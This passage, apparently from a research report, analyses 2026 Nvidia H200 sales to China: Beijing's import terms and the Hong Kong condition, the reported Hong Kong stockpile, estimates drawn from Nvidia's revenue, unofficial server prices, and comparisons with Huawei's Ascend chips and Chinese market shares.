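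For several companies together, the claim will probably remain true for years. The ten or so buyers that Washington had cleared could buy about 750,000 chips. Half of those would need 532 megawatts, about 92% of Hong Kong's data-centre capacity. The reported stock of 600,000 would need about one and a half times the city's total capacity. The vacant space at the end of 2025, plus everything then under construction or planned, comes to 782 megawatts, enough for about 550,000 H200s if nobody else used any of it.

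This helps to explain why the Financial Times's source, according to TechRepublic, called the struggle to use the chips in Hong Kong "a dilemma". A company that wanted only 10,000 chips would have found it more of an inconvenience, so the source was probably thinking of much larger numbers. Goel is also more careful than the Tom's Hardware headline, writing that limited capacity and power could make it difficult to deploy "large numbers" of the chips.

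Johor, in southern Malaysia, had 602 megawatts of data-center capacity under construction in mid-2026, more than Hong Kong had in operation, according to Cushman & Wakefield. But its vacancy rate at the end of 2025 was only 0.7%, so a newcomer would have to wait for new buildings there too, even with both governments' consent. Companies that bought their full allowances in 2026 would therefore have had to store most of the chips, unless Beijing let them into the mainland.

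## How many chips were delivered, and where did the rest go?

Nvidia probably sold between 90,000 and 120,000 H200s to Chinese customers by late October 2026, and in November it announced that it was no longer shipping them. This range is an estimate from Nvidia's revenue and a reported price, because the company did not publish the number of chips sold. Very probably at least 20,000 of the chips reached the mainland, and perhaps several times that many did. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Nobody has reported who owned them, and the figure is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia told its investors.

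### The Hong Kong stockpile

On 6 November Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the 600,000 chips were awaiting shipment to the mainland while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. ByteDance and Tencent had received one-thirtieth as many chips by August.

The Hong Kong government, Nvidia and the four Chinese companies that Reuters asked did not respond, according to AsiaOne. The Hong Kong government collects declarations on imported goods and might have been able to check the figure.

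Reuters' sources had put Nvidia's own stock of H200s at 700,000 in December 2025, and in August the Financial Times had put it at about 500,000, mainly for Chinese customers. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the stock fell by 200,000 and then rose by 100,000. Deliveries to China can't explain most of the fall, because there had been so few by August, but Nvidia could have sold H200s in other countries. It announced in March that it was restarting production, so it could also have made more.

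The apparent rise between August and November may not be real. All three figures are round numbers from unnamed people, and they measure different things. The Financial Times described the chips Nvidia held, while Reuters described the chips in Hong Kong, whoever owned them.

### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia's statements to investors are better evidence than the press reports, because the company can face lawsuits and penalties if it misleads its shareholders. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, finance chief Colette Kress said H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the H200s brought in less than $890 million. At $27,000 each, that is fewer than 33,000 chips.

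Sales then rose sharply. Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. This was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter. At $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would be about 89,000 chips.

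The price is the weakest part of this calculation. Reuters' sources gave it in December 2025, before Trump imposed the 25% duty on the chips. The duty probably did not raise the price, because Nvidia (2026) said in its July-quarter filing that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. But other costs had gone up, and Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in August. $2.4 billion would buy about 69,000 chips at $35,000 each, or 100,000 at $24,000.

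"Hopper data-centre products" is also a broader category than the H200. It could include networking parts or the weaker H20, although Beijing had been discouraging purchases of the H20 too. If it does include other products, the number of H200s would be lower.

At $27,000 per chip, sales in the two quarters come to between 89,000 and 122,000 H200s, depending on how far below 1% the July quarter was. Earlier sales would add little or nothing, since Reuters' sources said in mid-May that there had been no deliveries. Washington had approved nearly 880,000 chips by then, some of them AMD's, so Nvidia had sold at most about a seventh of that number. Nvidia wrote in its filing that it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments".

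The same filing reports $7.9 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the July quarter, but at least about $7 billion of that must have come from products other than licensed H200s. Nvidia sorts this revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, not by where the chips go. Sales to the Chinese company Lenovo therefore count as Chinese revenue even if Lenovo builds the chips into servers for a European bank, while sales to Taiwan's Foxconn count as Taiwanese even if the servers are for Tencent.

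### How many reached the mainland?

Reuters' November report cites one source's figure of about 10,000 chips for each of several internet companies, but gives no total for the mainland. If "several" means three to six, those companies' total would be 30,000 to 60,000. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold more than this.

More companies may have received batches than the source knew about. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms, and ten batches of 10,000 would make 100,000 chips, well within the range that Nvidia's revenue implies. But nobody has reported ten batches, and the match may be a coincidence.

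The other possibility is that some of the chips Chinese companies bought stayed in Hong Kong, either running in a data centre or in storage. This would fit both the Hong Kong condition and the city's limited data-centre space. But no report names a company that is using H200s there.

The table sets out the figures. Those for sales assume $27,000 per chip.

| Date (2026, unless stated) | What the figure covers | H200s | Basis |
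|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia's stock | 700,000 | Reuters' unnamed sources |
| Quarter to 26 July | Licensed sales to China | Under 33,000 | Revenue reported by Nvidia |
| August | Nvidia's stock, mainly for China | 500,000 | Financial Times |
| Quarter to 25 October | Licensed sales to China | About 89,000 | Revenue given by Kress, in AsiaOne |
| Early November | Obtained by several internet companies | About 10,000 each | One person, in AsiaOne |
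| Early November | Stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Two people, in AsiaOne |

### Who owned the stored chips?

Chinese companies can't have bought most of the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips from Nvidia under licence. Selling 600,000 chips would have brought in about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the October quarter. The highest estimate is that Chinese companies had bought 122,000, and at least 20,000 of those had gone to the mainland. That leaves at most about 100,000 in Hong Kong, a sixth of the stockpile.

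A chip's location does not show whether Nvidia has sold it. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records a sale when the customer gains control of the goods. Depending on the contract, this can happen when they leave the warehouse or only when they arrive. A chip stored in Hong Kong could therefore belong to either Nvidia or a customer such as Tencent.

Server makers such as Foxconn might own some of the stock. Nvidia could have sold chips to a Taiwanese company without counting them as sales to China, even if they were meant for Chinese buyers. But the roughly 510,000 chips that Nvidia's October-quarter sales don't account for would have cost about $14 billion, equal to three-quarters of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue between the July and October quarters. Kress is very unlikely to have left out such a large sum when describing the company's H200 business with China.

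Nvidia itself is the most likely owner of most of the chips, as the Financial Times's August report implied. Its inventory, which Kress put at $32 billion in August, was large enough to include them. She attributed the increase in inventory to preparations for the Vera Rubin launch. Companies record inventory at roughly what it cost them, not at its selling price. If Nvidia made its average 75% gross margin on a chip priced at $27,000 before duty, each H200 would cost it about $6,750. At that cost, 500,000 chips would make up $3.4 billion, around a tenth of the inventory.

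Nvidia also took a charge of $0.4 billion for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its financial year, from late January to late July. At $6,750 each, this would cover about 60,000 chips at most, so if Nvidia held 500,000, it evidently still expected to sell most of them somewhere. It had reason to, because Kress said in August that the company could not make enough chips to meet demand. A year earlier, Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip designed for China that had few other buyers.

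It is harder to explain how so many of Nvidia's chips could have got to Hong Kong. To ship them under licence, Nvidia would have had to bring them through the United States and pay the 25% duty. The duty on 600,000 chips would be about $4 billion if customs valued them at $27,000 each. Nvidia would have paid this for chips that Beijing had not agreed to let in, while telling investors to expect no data-centre computing revenue from China.

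The timing also raises doubts about the stockpile. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "very few" exports, and that reportedly included exports to Hong Kong. So almost the whole stockpile would have had to arrive in the next 16 weeks, at an average of more than 5,000 chips a day.

Reuters' sources may have given the total that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese buyers, including many chips that were still in Taiwan or the United States. That would resolve the problems with the duty and the dates, and bring the figure close to the Financial Times's 500,000. But this is only an inference, and it contradicts Reuters' report that the chips were in Hong Kong. There is good evidence that a large stock intended for China remained unsold and that Nvidia owned most of it, but weaker evidence that all of it was in Hong Kong.

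### Why did Nvidia stop shipping?

"We are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China," Kress said on 17 November, adding that Nvidia's forecast did not include any. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne. The date of the last shipment is also unclear.

The new information in November was that shipments had stopped. The forecast alone would not have meant much, because in August Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre computing revenue out of its outlook, citing "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty", and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products in China in the same quarter.

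The most likely reason is that Nvidia had run out of purchases that Beijing would approve. Nvidia wrote in its July-quarter filing that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales and that the company had been "unable to sell all the products for which we have licenses." The filing predates the halt, but Reuters found much the same situation in early November. If Beijing approved roughly one batch per company and then no more, Nvidia would have filled those orders and had no approved orders left to ship.

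Lower profit on sales to China may have played a part. Kress said in August that the Chinese shipments earned less than Nvidia's average margin, and the duty is an obvious cause. On a $27,000 chip, the duty could be as much as $6,750. If the chip also cost $6,750 to make, Nvidia would still keep $13,500, or 50% of the price. A company would not normally turn down that profit on chips it had already made unless it could sell them elsewhere without the duty. Nvidia probably could, because AI chips are in short supply, although some customers would not want an older model like the H200.

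American policy is another possible explanation for the halt. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) mentions tighter US export curbs in its headline, but Kress did not blame them, and Reuters did not report that Washington had withdrawn any H200 licences. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. His remark could refer to either government and is too general to explain the halt.

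The halt does not by itself prevent chips already in Hong Kong from entering the mainland. If a Chinese company owns them, it needs Beijing's approval but no further delivery from Nvidia. If Nvidia still owns them, Nvidia would have to resume sales first. Reuters repeated the figure of 600,000 on 18 November. There is no known later count, and no known report by early December that the chips had moved.

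### What H200s cost on the unofficial market

Reuters' sources said intermediaries had shipped small quantities of H200s by indirect routes, but did not say how many. One person said mainland sellers were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

The server's price of six million yuan is about $900,000, more than four times the $216,000 that its eight H200s would cost at Nvidia's reported price. A year earlier, the server cost around 2 million yuan, or roughly $300,000. The gap between the server's price and that of its chips was much smaller then, and might have covered little more than the rest of the server and the dealer's costs.

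More expensive memory explains some of the increase, since a server contains a lot of memory beyond what is on the Nvidia chips. But memory alone seems unlikely to have added $600,000 to the price of one machine. Reuters attributes the higher unofficial prices to the shortage of authorised supply, which sent buyers to intermediaries. Tighter enforcement against smuggling could also have raised prices by making each delivery riskier.

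The asking price of 6 million yuan per server is evidence of unmet demand on the mainland, but it comes from one person, and no buyer is known to have paid it. It also does not show how many servers would sell at that price. A few desperate companies could sustain a high price in a small market, and the price would probably fall quickly if Beijing let in even a fraction of the stockpile.

Official deliveries evidently did not lower the unofficial price. The recipients were among China's largest companies and presumably kept the chips for themselves. Smaller developers would still have had to rent computing power, use domestic chips or pay the unofficial price. Even the large companies wanted more than they got, judging by Tencent's licence requests and their orders for millions of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500.

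Beijing's approval was therefore worth a lot of money to a buyer. A batch of 10,000 chips cost about $270 million at Nvidia's price, plus the cost of building them into servers. At the unofficial price, servers with the same number of chips would cost more than $1.1 billion, if a dealer could find that many. Mainland buyers were willing to consider even higher prices for newer hardware. The same source said that servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

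Demand for H200s in Hong Kong seems to have been much weaker. Chinese companies with American licences bought no more than about 120,000 chips for the mainland and Hong Kong together, although Washington would have let them buy several times as many and Nvidia had the stock. The shortage of suitable data-centre space probably explains much of this. Some companies may also have delayed buying, hoping Beijing would relax its terms.

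## Do the terms serve Chinese AI developers, Chinese chipmakers or both?

Beijing's terms probably helped Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese AI developers in 2026. Several large developers got about 10,000 H200s each, enough for serious training but a small fraction of what they wanted. The chipmakers faced very little competition from the H200, although a shortage of fast memory kept them from meeting the demand. The Hong Kong condition is harder to explain as protection for chipmakers, because an H200 in Hong Kong can replace a domestic chip much as one in Shenzhen can.

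### The rationing account

The most common explanation is that Beijing is rationing the H200 so that China's leading developers get enough chips to train competitive models and the rest of the demand goes to domestic chips.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in April that Beijing had not let Chinese cloud companies buy the chips because it was trying to keep their investment focused on domestic industry. "My understanding is their cloud companies want to buy these chips," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. No H200s had reached Chinese buyers by then, so protectionism alone could explain Beijing's actions.

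After Beijing began to relent in July, analysts could no longer explain its policy by a single motive. Those Feng quoted called the plan a "middle-ground solution" that would temporarily ease the bottleneck in training advanced models and buy time for domestic chipmakers. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap in the near term.

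MERICS had reached much the same view early in the year, after the first preliminary approvals. Its analyst Wendy Chang called them "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions. MERICS also noted that Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the chipmakers' trade body, the China Semiconductor Industry Association, had conceded that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research.

Rationing explains why Beijing favoured a few large developers and wanted them to use the H200 for training. But the theory is hard to test, because almost any number of chips can count as "enough". Beijing provisionally cleared more than 400,000 in January, considered fewer than 200,000 in July and let in batches of 10,000 in August, and an analyst could have called each of these a balance between developers and chipmakers. The theory is informative only if the H200 does something that domestic chips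 can't, and if keeping it out helps domestic chipmakers.

### The argument in Chinese media

Chinese commentators have argued about the H200 in similar terms. Wang and Delach collected articles from state media and the business press and sorted them into arguments for and against buying the chip.

The case for buying is that China has plenty of engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power. *Securities Times*, a state-run financial newspaper, reported that heavy training work still favoured chips like the H100 and H200. Wang and Delach also cite a *People's Daily* interview from July 2025 about the limits of "the China-eligible H200" for training trillion-parameter models. They must mean the H20, the only one of the two that Nvidia could then sell to China. By their account, both articles acknowledge that China lacks computing power, but neither urges companies to buy H200s.

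The case for refusing is more explicit. *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening of American controls could not repair the damage to trust. Chinese companies had built systems around the H20 before Washington halted its export in April 2025. The newspaper also pointed out that domestic AI chips had entered official procurement lists. Other writers warned that every program written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would make it more expensive to switch to Chinese chips later. Some also raised security objections.

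Wang and Delach conclude that much of the most authoritative commentary describes renewed dependence as the main danger. This suggests Beijing has a reason to limit the H200 even when domestic chips are sold out, because developers that train on Nvidia's hardware keep their engineers and software on Nvidia's platform. But newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what officials decided, and Beijing did let in some chips despite these warnings.

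### How the H200 compares with Huawei's chips

Huawei's newest AI chips in 2026, the Ascend 950 series, come in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table compares them with the H200. The planned figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the launch figures for the 950PR come from TrendForce, which cited a Chinese technology site.

| | H200 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
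|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | No 4-bit mode | 2,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB planned, 112 GB at launch | 144 GB |
| Memory speed | 4.8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s planned, 1.4 TB/s at launch | 4 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 0.9 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Available from | 2024 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |

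For training, the H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. Ten thousand H200s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 146 days. The same number of Ascend 950s would need about 290 days at 40% efficiency and more than a year at 30%. The 30% figure may be more realistic, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, judges Huawei's CANN software to be far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. A developer could make up the difference by using twice as many Ascends, but would have to keep 20,000 chips working together.

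Inference depends more on memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H200 can read the whole model about 68 times a second and the 950DT about 57 times, but the 950PR only about 20 times. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole question at once and needs arithmetic more than memory speed. The 950DT is meant for generating the answer and for training.

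Price also favours using domestic chips for inference. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT will cost about $20,000, since Huawei has given no official price. At that price, and at $27,000 for an H200, the Nvidia chip offers nearly 50% more 8-bit computation per dollar, but the Huawei chip offers slightly more memory bandwidth per dollar. A company with both might well train on H200s and serve its users with Ascends even if officials had not suggested it.

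Huawei's main strength is linking chips together. A standard H200 server joins eight chips with Nvidia's fastest links, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its chips. According to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026), Huawei exhibited a newer machine in July with 1,024 Ascend 950s and a stated speed of a billion billion 8-bit operations per second. On paper, that equals about 505 H200s, so a company would need roughly 20 of these machines to match one batch of 10,000 H200s.

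The H200's speed advantage may not last long. In September Huawei brought forward the 950DT's successor, the 960DT, by nine months to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei plans for the new chip to perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would double the 950DT's speed and match the H200's. If the 960DT arrives on time and in quantity, the gap that H200 imports are meant to bridge will narrow in 2027. Quantity is more doubtful than timing because the 960DT will also need fast memory.

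### What Chinese developers train on

The best-known Chinese models were trained mostly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100, for China before Washington banned its export there. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025), chair of the House select committee on China, cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek had also used banned Nvidia chips.

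In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, but that persistent technical problems in training made the company go back to Nvidia. It kept the Ascend chips for inference. DeepSeek was therefore already dividing the work this way a year before H200s reached the mainland, and officials reportedly asked for the same division in July 2026.

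Training a large model on Chinese chips is possible. In 2025, Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. But Huawei employs the chips' designers and has a commercial reason to accept the extra work of training on them. An outside developer that loses two months to software faults may fall behind its rivals.

A batch of 10,000 H200s is useful for this kind of work. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's full training, which 10,000 H200s could supply in 12 days. Newer models need more, and developers run many experiments before each final run. A batch would keep a good research team busy, but it wouldn't let ByteDance match American companies that train on hundreds of thousands of newer chips.

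### Chips rented abroad

Chinese developers can also rent chips outside China. Tencent has access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud company with sites in Japan and Australia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Zuhair's *China’s Tencent Gains Access to the “Banned” NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 AI Chips*. Datasection has about 15,000 Blackwell processors and more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer, which the newspaper's sources identified as Tencent.

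A B200, one of the Blackwell models there, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 at 8-bit calculations, so Tencent would need about 4,400 of the 15,000 processors to match its August batch of H200s. The Financial Times wrote that Tencent had access to "a significant portion" of them, so this deal may well give it more computing power than the H200s Beijing let it bring into the mainland. An analyst at Bernstein, an investment research firm, thought Chinese companies might prefer to keep renting even when they could buy H200s.

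This weakens the idea that developers depended on Beijing's quota. It also helps explain why demand for H200s in Hong Kong was low, since a company that had to train outside the mainland anyway could rent newer chips in a finished data centre.

But renting chips abroad is a risky substitute. The customer doesn't control the building or the hardware. BIS is already reviewing the practice, and a new rule could cut off a training run. Smaller developers also can't sign billion-dollar contracts. An H200 on the mainland is slower than a rented B200, but a foreign data center owner can't shut it off.

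### Can domestic chipmakers meet the demand?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. To compare different models, Epoch AI converts them into the number of H100s with the same processing performance, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000. An H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same processor. By this measure:

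- The 90,000 to 120,000 H200s that Nvidia probably sold to Chinese customers by late October equal 10% to 14% of Huawei's output for the year.
- The ceiling of 200,000 reported in July equals 23%.
- The nearly 880,000 chips that Washington had approved by May, some of them AMD's, equal at least 100%.

If Beijing had admitted everything Washington approved, the imports would have added as much computing power as Huawei's entire production in 2026. A Chinese official who wanted to protect Huawei had good reason to worry about that many H200s, but much less to worry about batches of 10,000.

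It is less clear that more imports would have reduced Huawei's sales in 2026, because memory supply limits how many good chips the company can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Washington restricts its sale to China, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has coped by giving the 950PR a slower kind of memory, using up old stocks of Korean HBM in the earlier 910C, and obtaining some smuggled HBM.

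Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how few are close to the H200:

| Huawei chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only the 320,000 950DTs come near the H200's memory speed, and they reach customers late in the year. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM are also a smaller version with 96 gigabytes of memory. Half of Huawei's output is the 950PR, which suits only part of inference. The 910C is a better training chip than the 950PR because its memory is twice as fast, but Epoch AI expects the foreign memory it uses to run out in 2026.

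These are model-based estimates, and earlier ones were badly wrong. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Epoch AI's later figure for the same year is four times as high. Some of the difference may come from what each counted, since many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained foreign dies and memory. But Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

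Huawei's statements are not always clear either. 董 reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", its name for these large linked machines, with Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the same number but says the supernodes use 910C chips. TechNode's version is more plausible because 1,000 machines with 384 910Cs each would need 384,000 chips, which is well within Huawei's output. A thousand of the 1,024-chip machines would need 1,024,000 Ascend 950s, nearly all that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

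If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, most extra H200s go to customers that Huawei couldn't have supplied. Blocking them would then raise Huawei's prices rather than its sales in 2026, and leave some developers without chips. The stronger protectionist argument is about later years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but will have only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Chipmakers and their suppliers need to believe they will have customers when their new factories open, and a company that fills its data centres with H200s in 2026 may not need many Ascend chips in 2028.

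Smaller Chinese chipmakers may gain more from the restrictions than Huawei does. Buyers that can't get Huawei's Ascend chips have to consider Cambricon, Hygon or another domestic brand, but many would choose an H200 if they could.

### Market shares

Chinese chipmakers were already gaining ground before Beijing let in any H200s. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to eWeek, citing the market research firm IDC. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports from a later IDC study that Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28%.

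Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The shares imply a total market of about two million chips, so Cambricon shipped roughly 100,000.

Almost none of Nvidia's 678,000 chips can have been licensed H200s, since Kessler said "very few" had shipped by mid-July. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included banned Blackwell chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). The figures also measure the number of chips rather than computing power, and one fast chip can match several slow ones.

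A simple calculation suggests that if 200,000 H200s had arrived in the first half of the year in addition to all other chips, Nvidia's share would have been about 40% instead of 34%. With 400,000, it would have been 45%. Either figure would still have been below its 2025 share. Beijing is not responsible for the whole difference, because American licensing also held up the chips during part of that period. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists US restrictions, Beijing's promotion of domestic chips and its import approvals as causes of the fall in Nvidia's share.

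Other estimates give Chinese companies a larger share. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, with domestic chip suppliers at 56% and chips designed by the internet companies themselves at 23%. Huawei's Xu Zhijun claimed in October that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China (Jiemian News, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*, 2026). IDC's figures stop in June, when Huawei was about 106,000 chips behind Nvidia, so Huawei could have caught up since.

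Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that US restrictions cut the company's share of the Chinese market to effectively nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the 34% figure. Huang wants Washington to relax its controls and has an interest in making Nvidia's losses look large, just as Huawei has an interest in looking successful. In May Huang said that Huawei had had a record year and was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. IDC's figures support his claim about Huawei.

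Beijing also protects domestic chipmakers in ways other than limiting H200s. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. Wang and Delach mention subsidies of as much as $70 billion for the chip industry. The H200 terms mainly affect private companies not covered by the state-funding rule, and these companies are the largest buyers of AI chips.

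Some Chinese AI developers also design chips. Alibaba makes Qwen and owns T-Head, the second-largest Chinese supplier in IDC's figures. ByteDance is developing its own inference chips, according to eWeek. Both companies want H200s for training, but restrictions on Nvidia also make their own chips more useful to them.

### Three million graphics cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million units of an Nvidia product other than the H200, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Two sources put total Chinese orders above six million. The card costs about $11,400 and complies with US export rules. Nvidia designed it for professional workstations rather than large clusters, so it is probably more useful for inference than for training big models.

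This seems to count against the rationing account. If Beijing wants inference to run on domestic chips, it should object to six million Nvidia cards at least as strongly as to the H200.

But an order does not show that Beijing will let the cards in. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s in late 2025 and had received very few of them a year later. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Beijing has approved imports of the RTX Pro 5500. China Money Network writes that Chinese companies need approval even for Nvidia chips that meet American rules, which suggests that these cards need it too. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to end their tests and orders of a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had made for China.

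Nvidia can't make that many cards. One of Reuters' sources said the company could produce at most three million worldwide in 2027, and another said it had told partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. For six million cards, that would be 300,000 to 600,000. The upper figure is about as many chips as Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027.

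The orders may also exaggerate what companies want, since a buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs. But companies were still willing to order a weaker Nvidia product after years of official encouragement to buy Chinese, which is good evidence that domestic chips did not satisfy them in number or quality. Beijing's decision on whether to let the cards in during 2027 will be a better test of its wish to protect chipmakers than the orders are.

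### What could the Hong Kong condition protect?

Suppose ByteDance needs the computing power of 10,000 H200s for a new model. It can install H200s in Shenzhen, install them in Hong Kong and use them over a network, or buy about 20,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. If it chooses H200s, Huawei loses the same sale wherever they are installed. Keeping them in Hong Kong protects Huawei only if ByteDance can't use them as freely there as it could on the mainland.

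A shortage of data-centre space in Hong Kong may be an obstacle. At the end of 2025, the city's vacant data centres had room for at most 78,000 H200s, with only 9% of the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. As long as space is short, telling companies to use their H200s in Hong Kong is almost the same as refusing approval.

Any protection Huawei gets from Hong Kong's shortage of data centre space would weaken as the city builds more. The planned data centre at Sandy Ridge alone could run about 169,000 H200s. The Hong Kong government is speeding up approvals for the site, which Beijing would have little reason to want if it were counting on the shortage to protect Huawei. This is only weak evidence that Beijing isn't counting on it, because the city's officials have their own goals and may not have been thinking about the H200.

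The other obstacle is the mainland's data law, which makes it hard to serve mainland users from Hong Kong but leaves companies fairly free to train models there on public text. Companies therefore have reason to use H200s in Hong Kong for training, where domestic chips are weakest, and to run inference for mainland users on chips on the mainland.

Officials had reportedly already asked companies to use H200s for training, but that restriction is hard to enforce on the mainland. In Hong Kong, the data law limits the chips' use for inference, so the condition may protect Chinese chipmakers' inference business better than an instruction to companies would, without inspections.

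The Hong Kong condition could also protect Chinese chipmakers in the market for rented computing power. A cloud company with spare H200s in Shenzhen might rent them to smaller mainland firms, which MERICS describes as the customers now turning to domestic chips. H200s in Hong Kong would be less convenient for those firms because their data would have to leave the mainland. They can instead rent Chinese chips at home, for example through the Ascend 950 cloud service that Huawei planned to open in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

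The data law protects Huawei only partly. It doesn't prevent a company from training on H200s in Hong Kong instead of on Ascends, so Huawei would still lose training customers, and the 950DT is partly a training chip. A company could also use the H200s to serve users outside the mainland, and Huawei wants some of that business too. The first 950DT cluster opened in November to serve foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

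Chinese chipmakers may lose few sales to H200s in Hong Kong, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance already train on Nvidia chips in other countries. If Tencent put H200s in Hong Kong, it might rent fewer Blackwells in Japan and buy just as many Huawei Ascends as before. In that case Beijing could let its developers use H200s in Hong Kong without taking many sales from its chipmakers, and the limit on mainland imports would provide most of the chipmakers' protection. This seems the most convincing economic explanation of the Hong Kong condition, but it is an inference, as no official is known to have given a reason for the condition.

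### Waiting for looser rules

Companies may also have bought H200s to store in the hope that Beijing would relax its terms, as the Financial Times's source hoped in August. Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with Chinese companies owning up to about 100,000 H200s in Hong Kong, though no report identifies a company that does.

If an H200 costs $27,000 and is useful for five years, storing it for a year wastes about $5,400 of its value. In early 2027 the stored chip would also have to compete with Huawei's 960DT. But the unofficial mainland price of an H200 server in October was more than $110,000 per chip, so a company that expected to bring its chips across the border within a year could reasonably have thought the wait worthwhile.

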